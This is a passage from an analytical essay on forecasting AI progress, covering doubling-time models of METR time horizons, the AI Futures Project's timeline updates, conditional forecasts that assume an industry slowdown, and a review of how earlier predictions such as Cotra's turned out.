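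The early-2026 argument that reinforcement learning would soon run short of compute was a more detailed version of the same idea. If reinforcement learning compute grows tenfold a year and total compute grows 3.5-fold, reinforcement learning's share of the total multiplies by about 2.9 each year. That share would reach 100% in about 4.4 years if it started at 1%, but in about 14 months if it started at 30%. The argument gives a definite reason for growth to slow, but when that happens depends on the current share, which companies mostly keep secret. It also leaves out the possibility that developers will find another way to improve their models.

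Knowing the inputs to a trend may improve forecasts less than one would expect. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts based on cumulative production were only slightly better than plain time trends, and that the two methods usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. This is partly because, when production grows exponentially, a cost that depends on production also follows a steady trend over time, so both methods give nearly the same answer. Inputs help most when the forecaster has reason to think they will soon stop growing.

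### If each doubling takes less time than the last

Some forecasters expect AI capability to grow faster than exponentially, because better models will help researchers build still better ones. In the AI Futures model, a single parameter controls this. Here we can call it d, the time each doubling takes as a multiple of the one before. If the first doubling takes T, then n doublings take

T · (1 − d^n) / (1 − d).

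When d is 1, this becomes n times T, which is ordinary exponential growth. When d is above 1, growth slows, as in the Ebola model with p below 1. When d is below 1, infinitely many doublings take a total time of T / (1 − d). With a first doubling of 4 months and d = 0.9, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, uses its model to forecast when there will be an "automated coder", a system so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years of human work to one. The table shows when the 80% horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours if it started at the 4 hours METR measured for Claude Mythos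 Preview in spring 2026 and the first doubling took 4 months.

| d | Time needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 17 months | autumn 2027 |
| 0.9 | 24 months | spring 2028 |
| 1 | 36 months | spring 2029 |
| 1.1 | 54 months | autumn 2030 |
| 1.2 | 83 months | early 2033 |

By comparison, requiring three years of work instead of one adds only about six months at d = 1. In the AI Futures model, changing d alone moved the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2050. With one modeller's settings for everything else, a pure exponential gave 2035, but he gave that date little weight because it also depended on other uncertain assumptions.

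Nobody can measure d well, for the same reason nobody can find the ceiling of a sigmoid from its early data. If d is 0.9, each doubling takes 90% as long as the one before, so five doublings starting at 4 months take 16.4 months instead of 20. A modest error in the data on a few long tasks could hide that difference or create a false one.

This is one reason why Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, looked for other measures. They prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They project how fast uplift minus 1 is doubling, since an uplift of 1 means no help. Going from 1.2 to 1.4 then counts as one doubling. This avoids guessing what a horizon of several years means, but uplift is hard to measure without relying on engineers' self-reports.

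### Forecasts that state the response they assume

A forecaster can make people's reactions an explicit assumption. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development by much. They define it roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human ones without AI. They compared several methods:

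| Method | Expected date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures model, keeping only runs that match the acceleration at Anthropic | February 2027 |
| Continuing the recent trend in "research taste" (skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Continuing the rise in research speed-up per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Continuing the trend in Anthropic's automation of research tasks | late 2027 |
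| Exponential growth in staff's self-reported uplift | mid-2028 |

The dates agree more closely than the evidence justifies, because several of the methods use the same few months of data from Anthropic. The first result also relies on rare model runs, because it keeps only those that match the acceleration Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report in November. In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures model assigned that acceleration a probability of less than 4%. A model that assigned such a low probability to what happened may be wrong in other ways too. The team examined possible reasons for the low probability but reached no firm conclusion.

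The forecast is also reflexive, because the same article calls for an industry-wide pause. If the industry agrees to one and the researcher does not arrive in 2027, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong, like CDC's for Ebola. A planner needs a second forecast for the case in which people do respond, and a probability for each:

P(event) = P(slowdown) · P(event if slowdown) + P(no slowdown) · P(event if no slowdown).

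For example, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 if there were no slowdown. If we take 50%, and assume a 40% chance of a slowdown that would cut this to 10%, the overall probability is 34%. The 40% and 10% are invented, but a reader can dispute each separately, which is hard to do when a forecast gives only the overall probability.

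The condition also has to be clear enough to check. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and again in September 2026, and reasonable people could disagree about whether those pauses were a substantial slowdown. A condition such as "No leading developer stops its largest training run for more than three months" would be less ambiguous.

### How the AI forecasts turned out

In January, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast was a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, written after Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at 12 hours, she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, but Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and she found it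 hard to believe that AI would still fail half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months.

The revised figure looks much closer, since doubling from 12 hours every 3.6 months gives about 96 hours at the end of December, though METR may never be able to check that on comparable tasks. Cotra's January forecast was too low, but not absurdly so, because she had allowed a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. She was right to go above the long-run trend, but she would have done better by extending the recent one. On the tasks METR was then using, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 4.8 hours, that gives about 62 hours.

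Lee warned in April that the acceleration of the previous few months might be a statistical artefact. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that Opus 4.6's 80% horizon lay on a straight line through those of earlier models, which seemed to support the predicted slowdown. METR later estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about 4 hours, which makes that reading doubtful, since Claude Opus 4.5's had been 27 minutes on the older tasks. The slowdown could still come in 2027, but the post's projected return to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026 now looks wrong.

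The AI Futures Project's forecasts have been both too fast and too slow. When the project graded its original scenario, published in April 2025, against the events of 2025, progress had run at about 65 to 75% of the predicted pace. According to 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, the December 2025 version of the project's model gave May 2031 as a representative date for automated coding. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029. By April he had moved it to mid-2028, partly because he had shortened his estimate of METR's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. In November, the team estimated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the original scenario.

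That last comparison depends on METR's rough guess about AI's share of the acceleration at Anthropic. It also concerns the pace of research, not the length of real tasks that agents complete. Naam found the scenario far too optimistic about task length. A forecast can underestimate progress on benchmarks while overestimating progress on ordinary work.

For time horizons up to late 2026, extrapolating the recent trend unchanged beat most attempts to adjust it. Cotra's median, the seven-month trend, the sigmoid and the predicted slowdown were all too low. The 89-day trend was probably too high, though by less. But the four low forecasts aren't independent tests, because they all missed the same acceleration. A method that follows the latest growth rate will look best after any lasting acceleration, but it would have looked worst after the surge in Internet traffic of 1995 and 1996.
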